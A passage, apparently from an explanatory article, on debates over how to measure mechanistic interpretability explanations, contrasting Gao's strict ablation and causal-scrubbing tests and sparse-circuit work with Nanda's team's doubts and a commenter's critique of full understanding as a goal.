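4. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

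The second measure tests circuits by causal scrubbing, which replaces the model's internal values with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. Again, the model should perform as well as before.

MIB's featurizers and circuits don't have to come with an explanation in words, so Gao's first measure is much more demanding than anything on its leaderboards. He says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone can think of. Researchers therefore have to use weaker measures and make progress by passing gradually harder tests. The incentive to move to harder tests is weak, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive than last year's circuit did on an easier one. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour. A leaderboard with a fixed metric can't easily do this, since it rewards a higher score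 on the same test.

His example is his team's work on sparse circuits. The 26-head circuit for the Mary-and-John task contains over 1,600 attention channels (64 per head) and leaves out a large part of the network. Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Its test is also somewhat stricter. Wang and colleagues replaced only attention heads, and they used averages over similar sentences, which still carry information about the grammar of the task. Gao's team replaces everything outside its circuit with averages over all kinds of text, so the circuit cannot rely on that information.

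However, his team gets these simple circuits by training new models designed to be easy to interpret. Gao guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models. Nanda's team sees no sign that models designed this way will become cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones. Gao accepts that his approach can't scale to that level by itself, but hopes that researchers could learn from a fully understood GPT-1, OpenAI's first and smallest GPT model, how to build an understandable GPT-2, and so on.

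Nanda's team accepts such work as one of several approaches worth trying, but lists further reasons for doubt. SAEs and similar methods still reconstruct activations with large errors. When researchers remove a component from a model, other components partly compensate, which makes it hard to see what the removed one did.

A commenter on Gao's post questions whether full understanding is a coherent goal. The commenter argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would be almost as hard, because it means ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. If Gao would settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain, the commenter sees little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one. The commenter still wants people to pursue most of these projects, partly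 because they are more likely to apply to future models that work very differently.
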